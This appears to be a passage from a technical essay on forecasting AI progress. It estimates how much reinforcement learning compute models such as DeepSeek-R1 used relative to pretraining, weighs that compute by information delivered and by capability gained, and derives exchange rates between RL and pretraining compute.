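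A forecaster needs FLOP to compare a run with a requirement and GPU-hours to work out what the run costs. The two are easy to confuse. For example, someone who converts this developer's whole budget to FLOP at the pretraining rate per dollar would overestimate its RL compute fourfold.

Precision also complicates the measurement, because a FLOP total counts all operations equally even though chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia generated Llama-Nemotron's rollouts at 8 bits and updated the model at 16, while DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its parameters at 4 bits during generation.

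### DeepSeek-R1 measured both ways

DeepSeek didn't say how many rollouts it used to train R1 when it released the model in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens from the paper's graphs. It took the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 problems per step and 64 rollouts per problem. This gave 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning used roughly 20 percent as much compute as pretraining. Erdil, who made the estimate, warned that the batch size was his biggest source of uncertainty.

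*DeepSeek-R1* now reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues round this to 100,000 and call it 3.75 percent of pretraining compute. Their percentage is a share of GPU-hours, since pretraining took about 2.66 million.

Given these hours, the early estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP was too high. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. At a more realistic 30 percent of that speed, they would have done 1.1 × 10²³, less than a fifth of the estimate. Even using 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at the 8-bit speed Erdil assumed for these chips, they could have done at most 5.5 × 10²³.

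The error appears even larger when calculated from the token count. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts, while the early estimate implied 524 million. At 4,000 tokens per rollout, the run would have used 21 billion tokens and 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate. The true average may be higher, because rollouts grew longer late in training. But even if every rollout had reached the length limit, the 8N rule would give only 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, and including attention would roughly double that.

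| How to estimate R1-Zero's RL compute | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate, 524 million rollouts | 6.1 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| GPU-hours at full 16-bit speed | 3.6 × 10²³ | 11% |
| GPU-hours at 30% of full speed | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3% |
| 5.3 million rollouts, all at the length limit | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% |
| 5.3 million rollouts of 4,000 tokens | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| GPU-hours compared directly | – | 3.8% |

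If the last FLOP figure is right, the chips ran at only about 2 percent of full 16-bit speed, compared with 34 percent in pretraining. Such a low figure is plausible given the schedule. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, only 16 per chip, and used each batch for 16 training steps. The run therefore had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each user at the time. At that speed, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 tokens takes 22. If every round had to wait for one rollout to reach the token limit, the waiting would account for about 143 of the run's 198 hours. The real wait may have been shorter, because DeepSeek drafted several tokens at once, partly to finish the longest rollouts sooner.

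Low chip speed also explains why the early cost estimate was much closer than the FLOP estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero, at the same $2 per GPU-hour, is $202,000. Epoch AI assumed far too many rollouts, which raised the cost estimate, but also assumed that the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining, which lowered it, so the two errors partly cancelled.

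It is also unclear which runs to count, because the 3.75 percent is for R1-Zero, which isn't the model DeepSeek released as R1. DeepSeek started R1 from the same base model and used R1-Zero's answers to create some of the first training examples. R1's own reinforcement learning took 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5 percent of the pretraining hours. Adding R1-Zero and 5,000 GPU-hours for creating data brings the total to 147,000, or 5.5 percent.

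The revision makes little difference to a forecaster who counts RL and pretraining FLOP equally. Replacing 20 percent with 0.2 percent lowers R1's total by about a sixth, which moves a forecast by less than two months if supply grows 3.6-fold a year. It matters much more for the exchange rate between the two, because the same improvement from a hundredth of the RL compute means a hundred times as much improvement per FLOP. Epoch AI was still using the one-fifth figure when it described R1-Zero's gains as the product of a relatively small investment, and the newer numbers put that investment far lower.

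### The public record

For developers other than DeepSeek, the evidence on RL budgets is a few technical reports, some charts and several outside guesses. The most recent guesses in the table below come from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kourabi and Patel don't explain how they arrived at these figures, which cover all post-training.

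| Date | Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | OpenAI o1 to o3 | Tenfold increase | o1 probably below 10% | OpenAI chart; share guessed by Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% of GPU-hours, perhaps 0.2% of FLOP | *DeepSeek-R1*; FLOP from the token count |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | Below 1% | Nvidia; share from Epoch AI |
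| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | About 460 million tokens | Below 0.01% | Microsoft; estimate by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | xAI Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Roughly tenfold increase | Not given | xAI, as reported by Khatri and colleagues |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | Probably below 5% at launch | Guess by Kourabi and Patel |
| January 2026 | Qwen models | Not given | About 5% | Guess by Kourabi and Patel |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not given | Unknown | *DeepSeek-V4* |

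The figure for Llama-Nemotron has the same weakness as the estimate for R1. Epoch AI converted Nvidia's hours into about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming the chips ran at 30 percent of full speed. It compared this with the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP Meta used to pretrain the original model. If the chips ran as slowly as DeepSeek's apparently did, the total would be closer to 10²² FLOP.

The tenfold figure for the jump from o1 to o3 comes from a chart of AIME competition scores that OpenAI showed when it announced o3. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute the horizontal axis measured. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks it must be RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 percent. He considers that score unlikely for a model with so little total training.

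The DeepSeek-V4 report shows that even fairly open developers don't always disclose how much compute their reinforcement learning used. It says that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. It describes the algorithm and software used for the special ​ist models' reinforcement learning but gives no total for rollouts, tokens or hours. If ten specialists each had as many rollouts as R1-Zero, at 4,000 tokens each, together they would have used about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or just under 1 percent of pretraining. This is only an illustration, and the real total could be many times higher, because DeepSeek built its new system for rollouts of up to a million tokens.

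Closed developers disclose less. OpenAI hasn't said how many parameters o1 and o3 have, how many rollouts they trained on or how it measures training compute for reasoning models. Without the parameter count, a forecaster couldn't convert a token count into FLOP. The base model is also uncertain. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o, while Epoch AI treats this as a best guess for o1. According to Epoch AI, nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they use for experiments before a final run, and it might be far more than the run itself uses.

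### Why tenfold jumps can't last

In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI used this patchy record to forecast that growth in RL compute would have to slow. RL compute had grown tenfold from o1 to o3 in only four months. Once RL makes up most of a run's compute, its growth has to slow to that of total training compute, which is fourfold a year.

The hypothetical developer would face this limit immediately. It has 150 units of compute, 50 of them for reinforcement learning. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, it will have about 238 units in four months, but a tenfold increase in RL compute would take 500. Even if the developer reused its old base model and used all 238 units for reinforcement learning, its RL compute would grow less than fivefold, and after that it could grow only fourfold a year.

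To estimate when RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs and its growth would slow, Josh You needed to know how far it was below the 10²⁶ FLOP or more that those runs used. He thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, because two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, appeared to have used more than 10²³ FLOP in their reasoning stage. Both figures now look doubtful. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 months starting from the early R1 estimate, or about 21 months starting from the estimate based on token count. The hundredfold correction therefore delays the slowdown by about ten months but doesn't prevent it.

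Developers may also reach the limit sooner than expected from FLOP alone, because they pay for chips by the hour. If a developer's chips ran twenty times slower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, as DeepSeek's may have, RL would take as much chip time as pretraining when it used 5 percent as many FLOP.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the same early stage in January 2025. He wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion requires only three tenfold increases, which would take a year at the pace from o1 to o3.

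By October 2026, about 18 months after o3's release, jumps at that pace would have multiplied RL compute by about 30,000. If o3 had used ten times the early estimate for R1, RL compute would have reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP growing fourfold a year would have reached only about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the jumps must have ended well before then. The case is weaker if o3 started from ten times R1's token count, because with that start and a jump every five months instead of four, RL compute would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still fit within the frontier run.

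Kourabi and Patel's guesses suggest that some developers were still far from the limit at the start of 2026. They put post-training for the Qwen models at about 5 percent of pretraining compute, and thought Google had increased its share since Gemini 2.5 Pro but still used little compared with its rivals. Something other than the total budget was presumably holding these developers back. It may have been the supply of problems, which Josh You had already named as a reason growth might stall early. A project that collected programming tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes ended up with 21,336 usable ones, and a copy of a single website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000. If problems aren't the obstacle, a developer at 5 percent has room for one tenfold increase and one doubling before its RL compute equals its pretraining compute.

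## Weigh the compute by the information it delivers

A forecaster with a figure for RL compute must also decide how much each FLOP should count. One option is to weight compute by the information it gives the model to learn from. This information is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount a person learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. A pass-or-fail score at the end of a long rollout contains very little information, so this method gives the compute used for that rollout very little weight.

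### The argument for a discount

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares pretraining with reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a language model predicts each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, and specifying one takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are far more common than others, so a model that has learned only their frequencies has about 11 bits left to learn from each one. A model already trained on trillions of tokens can predict most of that information from context. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of the training run.

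In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score gives the model at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in its May 2025 version, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for reasoning training in that period, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Rollouts on agentic tasks are much longer. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens were output, which would mean less than one bit per million output tokens.

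On these figures, a pretraining token delivers at least 30,000 times as much information as a token in a 10,000-token rollout, and at least 3 million times as much as one in a million-token rollout. The ratio per FLOP is a third larger, because generating a token and training on it takes about 8N FLOP, compared with 6N for a pretraining token. Even with the shorter rollouts, the hypothetical developer's 50 units of RL compute would count as about a thousandth of one unit.

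Ord doesn't propose this weighting. His figures are limits on how much a model could learn, and the discount is justified only if a bit of information is worth the same from either kind of training.

The figure of 3 bits is probably too high. Ord checked it against GPT-4, which he takes to have 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data, and found about 3 bits of storage per token. But this assumes that each parameter stores about 30 bits, roughly the space a number takes up in memory. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of fine-tuning experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites earlier work in which neural networks could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only about 0.2 bits per token. Replacing 3 bits with 0.2 still leaves a gap of about 2,000 times at the shorter rollout length, so the discount still applies.

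The limit of one bit per rollout is better supported. Thinking Machines Lab derives it for policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes DeepSeek's. Each update multiplies the change that would make a rollout more likely by the rollout's score relative to the others. That change depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so it contains no new information about which answers are right. All new information about the task comes from the score, and a score with B possible values contains at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size. Other algorithms could extract more information from the same rollout, for example by also training the model to predict how its environment will respond.

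### How the pass rate changes the count

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that long rollouts are only half the problem. He splits the efficiency of training into two factors:

Bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long rollouts reduce the first factor. The second depends on p, the probability that the model gives the right answer. Supervised learning, which includes pretraining, shows the model the right answer, so the model learns −log₂ p bits. The less likely the model thought that answer was, the more it learns. Reinforcement learning only tells the model whether its own answer was right, and on average this gives it at most

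H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1 percent, for example, a success provides 6.6 bits of information, but 99 attempts in 100 fail. Each failure provides only about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain beforehand. The average is 0.081 bits per attempt. Patel simplifies the comparison by assuming a single-token answer, which leaves out the effect of rollout length.

| Pass rate | Supervised learning (bits per sample) | Reinforcement learning (bits per sample) | Ratio |
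|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

Reinforcement learning does better than supervised learning when the pass rate is above one half, but Patel thinks this is misleading. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000, about the chance of guessing a token at random, needs five such increases to reach a pass rate of 1, and reinforcement learning is competitive only in the last. Before that, training is also very noisy, because most batches contain no successes and the rare success causes a large jump.

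This is a good description of a model that learns everything by reinforcement learning, but reasoning models start with a much higher pass rate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, which corresponds to 0.62 bits per rollout at the start and 0.76 at the end. The maximum is one bit, at a pass rate of 50 percent. The AIME was a test, not the training set, but if the training problems were about as hard, R1-Zero's pass rate reduced the information per rollout by less than a factor of two from that maximum. The pass rate matters much more for problems at the edge of a model's ability. At 1 percent, a developer needs about 12 times as many rollouts for each bit as at 50 percent.

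### DeepSeek-R1 in bits

Epoch AI's early estimate put R1's reinforcement learning at 2 trillion tokens, which would deliver 2 × 10⁸ bits at one bit per 10,000 tokens. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each delivers 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, about 220,000 times as many. But the 2-trillion-token estimate was too high. Thinking Machines Lab instead counts one bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, and by that count pretraining delivered about 8 million times as many bits as reinforcement learning.

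If all bits were equally useful, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have been equivalent to pretraining on 1.8 million more tokens of text. That would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 17 minutes on a single H100 at 40 percent of full speed. It's very hard to believe that so little extra pretraining would have produced R1-Zero's gain on the AIME.

Correcting the numbers doesn't weaken Ord's argument much. Ord stresses that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less. If DeepSeek-V3 stored 2 bits in each of its 671 billion parameters, it kept at most 1.3 × 10¹² bits from pretraining, which is still 250,000 times what R1-Zero could have received from its rewards. Ord similarly argues that pretraining would have to teach a model less than one bit per million tokens to fall below the limit for million-token rollouts, and that frontier models probably learn far more than that,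 given their size relative to their data. He seems right, so the mistake is more likely the premise that bits are interchangeable.

### Why bits differ in value

A bit measures how surprising information is, and surprising information can be useless. If a developer rewarded a model for guessing coin tosses, the pass rate would stay at one half and every guess would deliver a full bit, but the model would learn nothing. Much pretraining text also contains surprising but useless information. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Patel adds that internet text may explain how to do something without including the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

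*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay replying to Ord and Patel, proposes that reinforcement learning works because the little information a reward contains is all about success. Its author initially agreed with Ord and found the method's success mysterious, since models often improve a lot within a few hundred steps and sometimes within ten. In this account, pretraining supplies a great many bits about the wrong objective. Predicting a particular token in the middle of a solution usually has little to do with whether the solution works, so most of what the model learns from it is noise for the task.

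The essay's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation gives the model a correction at every token. The essay is explicitly speculative and reports no experiment of its own, but Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They limited how much information a model could retain from training and compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning under the same limit.

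The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. Training left the original parameters fixed and changed only a small set of new numbers. A fixed random formula spread their effect across the network. With 13 new numbers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised learning on worked answers reached 83 percent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and supervised learning 84 percent.

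Each number took up 16 bits, so the update was 208 bits in total. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that is as much information as about 70 tokens of pretraining text, or a short paragraph. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data, so the rewards could have delivered up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the update could hold.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much irrelevant detail the model has to store. Training a model to imitate a worked answer doesn't show which features of the answer matter, so the model has to store the useful steps along with the incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success correlate with high rewards, and the others average out over many attempts.

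The jump from 76 to 91 percent overstates how much the model learned. In a second set of tests with a different setup, the same untrained model already scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8. Part of the first gain therefore probably came from things like answer format. But across six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. The researchers also suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge, so that training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

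Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes similar compression outside mathematics, in programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. The researchers compressed what Qwen3.5-4B had gained in each field to a few kilobytes. They could then prove that the compressed model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind would be 9 to 51 percent above the base model's. To achieve this, they first trained a teacher without a size limit, then had the small version learn from the teacher's judgement of every token. Using reinforcement learning on the small update alone, without the teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15 percent on average. Although the finished skill takes up very few bits, learning it from sparse rewards was easier when the update could be larger.

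Experiments also support Ord's premise that reinforcement learning delivers few bits. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which delivered at most 320,000 bits. An update with 3 million adjustable numbers, the smallest the lab's method allows, did as well as retraining all 8 billion parameters. In supervised learning on large datasets, small updates did worse than full retraining once they ran out of capacity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed a model's parameters about one-seventh as much as supervised fine-tuning did but produced a larger gain.

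The number of bits needed to store what a model learns from the same data can vary between models. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how far they could compress an update before the model lost more than a tenth of what it had gained. On the same mathematics data, one Qwen model needed 0.41 bits per number in the update, while a closely related model already specialised in mathematics needed 1.03.

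Some bits even made the model worse. When David and colleagues trained a model on correct answers paired with the reasoning for other problems, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. Compressing the damaging update raised accuracy to 82.9 percent, above its starting point. These were supervised experiments, so they don't measure reinforcement learning, but they are evidence against giving every bit the same value.

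The shortage of bits still matters. The 2026 reply to Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works only when the base model is already strong and the required change is small, so it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add mid-training, a stage in which the model learns from text that resembles the later tasks until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful. Patel makes the same objection to the claim that reward bits are especially valuable, since a model can collect them only after something else has raised its pass rate. A few hundred bits may therefore help a model a great deal if it has unused ability, but hardly at all otherwise. Ord guesses that the shortage limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth.

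### What denser feedback saves

If the value of training were proportional to the bits of information it delivers, giving a model thousands of times more feedback on the same problems should cut the compute needed for training by a factor of thousands. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment close to this. It uses on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to merge V4's specialists, in which a teacher model grades every token a student model writes. The company compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a strong player grade each move.

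The researchers trained a teacher from Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then trained a fresh copy of the base model to learn from that teacher. The student matched the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. This reduction is large, but much smaller than the increase in feedback, which went from one score per rollout to one per token. Part of the reduction also came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

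*On-Policy Distillation* also compares the compute needed to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from about 60 to about 70 percent. This comparison is harder to reconcile with the discount.

| Method | Feedback | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating more worked solutions from a stronger model | Every token | About 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, by extrapolation |
| Reinforcement learning | One score per rollout | Roughly the same |
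| On-policy distillation | Every token | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's grading |

Imitation gives feedback at every token but takes about as much compute as reinforcement learning, while two methods with equally dense feedback differ ninefold in compute. The compute required seems to depend on whether the feedback concerns the mistakes the student actually makes. The figures in the first two rows are rough, because the researchers extrapolated the one for imitation from a smaller run and based the one for reinforcement learning on 17,920 GPU-hours that the Qwen team reported for a similar model. But these estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to fit a weighting by bits.

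Thinking Machines Lab interprets the small amount of compute needed for distillation as a sign that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, not that the compute is wasted. Once a model has found a strategy, another can learn it with little compute. A developer copying an existing system can skip the search, but the developer of the first transformative system would have no system to copy. A forecast of when that system arrives therefore has to include the compute used for the search.

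### How developers can get more from a rollout

Developers can get more than one bit per rollout, and each way of doing so would change a weight based on bits. The simplest is to give partial credit. If a program runs ten tests on a model's code and scores it by the number passed, the score has 11 possible values and can contain up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory contain 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

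Process rewards grade the steps of a rollout as well as its result. With a hundred steps, each marked right or wrong, the limit on information per rollout rises to 100 bits. The model can also learn that a failed attempt began well, which a single score can't show. Reliable step graders have been hard to build for language models, and DeepSeek's R1 paper describes why.

A value function estimates, partway through a rollout, how likely the attempt is to succeed. It improves samples per FLOP, the other factor in Patel's formula, because the developer can get a signal without running the whole rollout. Value functions were standard in earlier reinforcement learning, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, they have done worse on language models than simpler methods like DeepSeek's.

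Curricula keep the pass rate near one half by giving the model harder problems as it improves. In games, having the model play against a copy of itself has the same effect, because an equal opponent wins about half the time. Either method can recover the twelvefold loss of information at a pass rate of 1 percent, but neither can raise a pass-or-fail score above one bit.

A forecaster who weighted FLOP by bits would have to revise the weight whenever a developer changed its scoring. Switching from a pass-or-fail score to one based on ten tests could more than triple a run's weight, even if its compute and final ability hardly changed.

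### What longer tasks cost

The argument from information is much stronger as a warning about how much compute reinforcement learning could need. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if they averaged 4,000 tokens. At a million tokens each, they would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before counting attention, nearly half of V3's pretraining compute. The scores would still provide at most 5.3 million bits. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman's remark that for projects that take a month, a model would get one bit of learning per month.

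For scale, the genome in Cotra's genome anchor holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. If a model of V3's size had to learn that much from rewards, at one bit per rollout, it would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with rollouts of 10,000 tokens and 1.8 × 10²⁷ with rollouts of a million. The first figure is below the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest training runs in 2025, and the second is far above it. Nobody knows how many bits a transformative system would have to learn this way, but the length of its training tasks could determine whether a developer has enough compute to train it.

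The extra compute that RL needs when feedback is sparse belongs in the compute requirement, where Cotra's effective horizon length already accounts for it. Sparse feedback doesn't determine how much a FLOP of RL compute should count once a developer has used it. For R1-Zero, weighting by bits is wrong by orders of magnitude, and no other fixed value per bit would work for every model and task. A forecaster who wants a weight has to compare the capability gained from RL compute with what the same compute would have added in pretraining.

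## Weigh the compute by the capability it buys

The exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute is the number of units of pretraining compute needed to match the capability gain from one unit of RL compute. The first reasoning models suggest a rate in the tens or hundreds. But the rate falls as the RL budget grows, and it is probably between two thirds and two for the developer with 100 units of pretraining compute and 50 of RL compute.

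### Two steps to an exchange rate

A forecaster first needs a model's test scores before and after reinforcement learning (RL), and the amount of compute the RL used. The forecaster then works out how much more pretraining compute the same base model would have needed to improve as much. Dividing that extra pretraining compute by the RL compute gives the amount of pretraining compute that one unit of RL compute was equivalent to, on average, over the run.

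Suppose a developer has used 100 units for pretraining, and 5 units of RL compute then raise the model's score on some test from 40 to 60. The developer knows from earlier models that each tenfold increase in pretraining adds 20 points. Pretraining alone would have needed 1,000 units to reach 60, which is 900 more than the developer used, so the average rate is 900/5, or 180. In general, if RL compute is a share s of pretraining compute, and its gain matches that of multiplying pretraining by m, then

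Average exchange rate = (m − 1) / s

It is hard to find m because nobody pretrains a frontier model ten times longer just for comparison. A test that takes less compute is to give a second copy of the model the same amount of compute as further pretraining. *RLP* (2025), which describes a way of using reinforcement during pretraining, sets up two baselines. One copy continues ordinary pretraining on the 170 million tokens that the new method used. The other gets as many tokens as ordinary pretraining could process with the new method's total FLOP, so only this baseline uses an equal amount of compute. An equal-compute baseline can only show whether the rate is above or below one. To get a number, the researchers would have to keep pretraining that copy until it performed as well as the model trained with the new method.

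The average gain per rollout can also hide a steep decline. In another *RLP* experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 34.0 percent across a set of mathematics and science tests before training. After training, it averaged 41.4 percent with 4 rollouts at a time, 42.2 percent with 16 and 41.8 percent with 32. The first 4 rollouts therefore added 7.4 points and the next 12 only 0.8, nearly thirty times less per rollout. Differences this small could be partly noise, but a forecaster estimating the value of further RL compute needs the gain from the later rollouts, which the average would badly overstate.

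### The early gains

The usual evidence for a high rate is OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, o1 set to reason at length. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

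DeepSeek-R1-Zero made a similar gain on the AIME. According to Epoch AI, its score rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps, about the same gain that DeepSeek later reported for the full run.

Epoch AI doesn't calculate an exchange rate for either case, but the formula above gives one for any assumption about how much pretraining would have produced the same gain.

| Increase in pretraining that would match the gain | RL at 10% of pretraining (upper guess for o1) | RL at 20% (early estimate for R1-Zero) | RL at 0.2% (token count for R1-Zero) |
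|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10 | 5 | 500 |
| Tenfold | 90 | 45 | 4,500 |
| Hundredfold | 990 | 495 | 49,500 |

Nobody knows which row is right. For the rate to be as low as one in the o1 case, 10 percent more pretraining would have to add 29 points on GPQA Diamond, which is not credible. So the rate was well above one at the time, but the evidence is consistent with any rate from 5 to tens of thousands. Both cases date from the start of reasoning training, when developers had used almost no RL compute.

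### What else changed between the models

o1's base model is uncertain, and if OpenAI started from something better than GPT-4o, part of the gain came from pretraining. R1-Zero doesn't have this problem, because DeepSeek named the base model and published that model's score.

Both cases have a problem with the choice of tests. GPQA Diamond, MATH and AIME all consist of short questions with answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning for reasoning trains models on this kind of question. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming but did not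 improve its results in every subject.

The exchange rate is negative on a test where the score fell. More pretraining has usually improved models on most subjects at once, so an exchange rate measured on mathematics is probably too high for forecasting a system that can do most kinds of work.

Longer answers are a bigger complication, because a reasoning model writes far more before it answers and some of its gain comes from that extra computation. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, draws on his earlier comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which he takes to be its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and measured how far below that line the base model fell at the same length. That gap is the gain from training without extra computation per answer. The rest of the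 gain came from longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long on MATH.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Reinforcement learning also taught the model to make use of the longer answers, so there is a case for crediting it with the whole gain. The whole gain counts if the forecast assumes that the transformative system can write thirty times as much for each task. If the forecast instead fixes the compute used to run the system on each task, only the gain at equal answer length counts.

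The choice greatly changes the rate. Suppose a model gained 24 points on GPQA Diamond, split as in the table, and the full gain was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the 9 points gained at equal length are equivalent to a 100^(9/24), or 5.6-fold, increase. If RL compute is 10 percent of pretraining compute, counting only those 9 points lowers the rate from 990 to 46.

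### OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it charted the model's AIME accuracy against RL compute and against inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale, and Ord noticed that the RL line was only about half as steep. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

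A later chart, which tracks o1 and then o3 during training, fits this estimate. Accuracy on another version of the AIME climbs from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. Ord also compared finished models and found that o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's score, as the difference in slopes predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord infers the increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 isn't separate evidence for the pattern.

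Ord compares RL compute with pretraining by using two older estimates that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Achieving the same effect as 1,000 times more inference through reinforcement learning would take a million times more RL compute. On this reckoning, a millionfold increase in RL compute would be worth about 100 times more pretraining, which is roughly the increase between each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Multiplying RL compute by some factor is then worth multiplying pretraining compute by the cube root of that factor.

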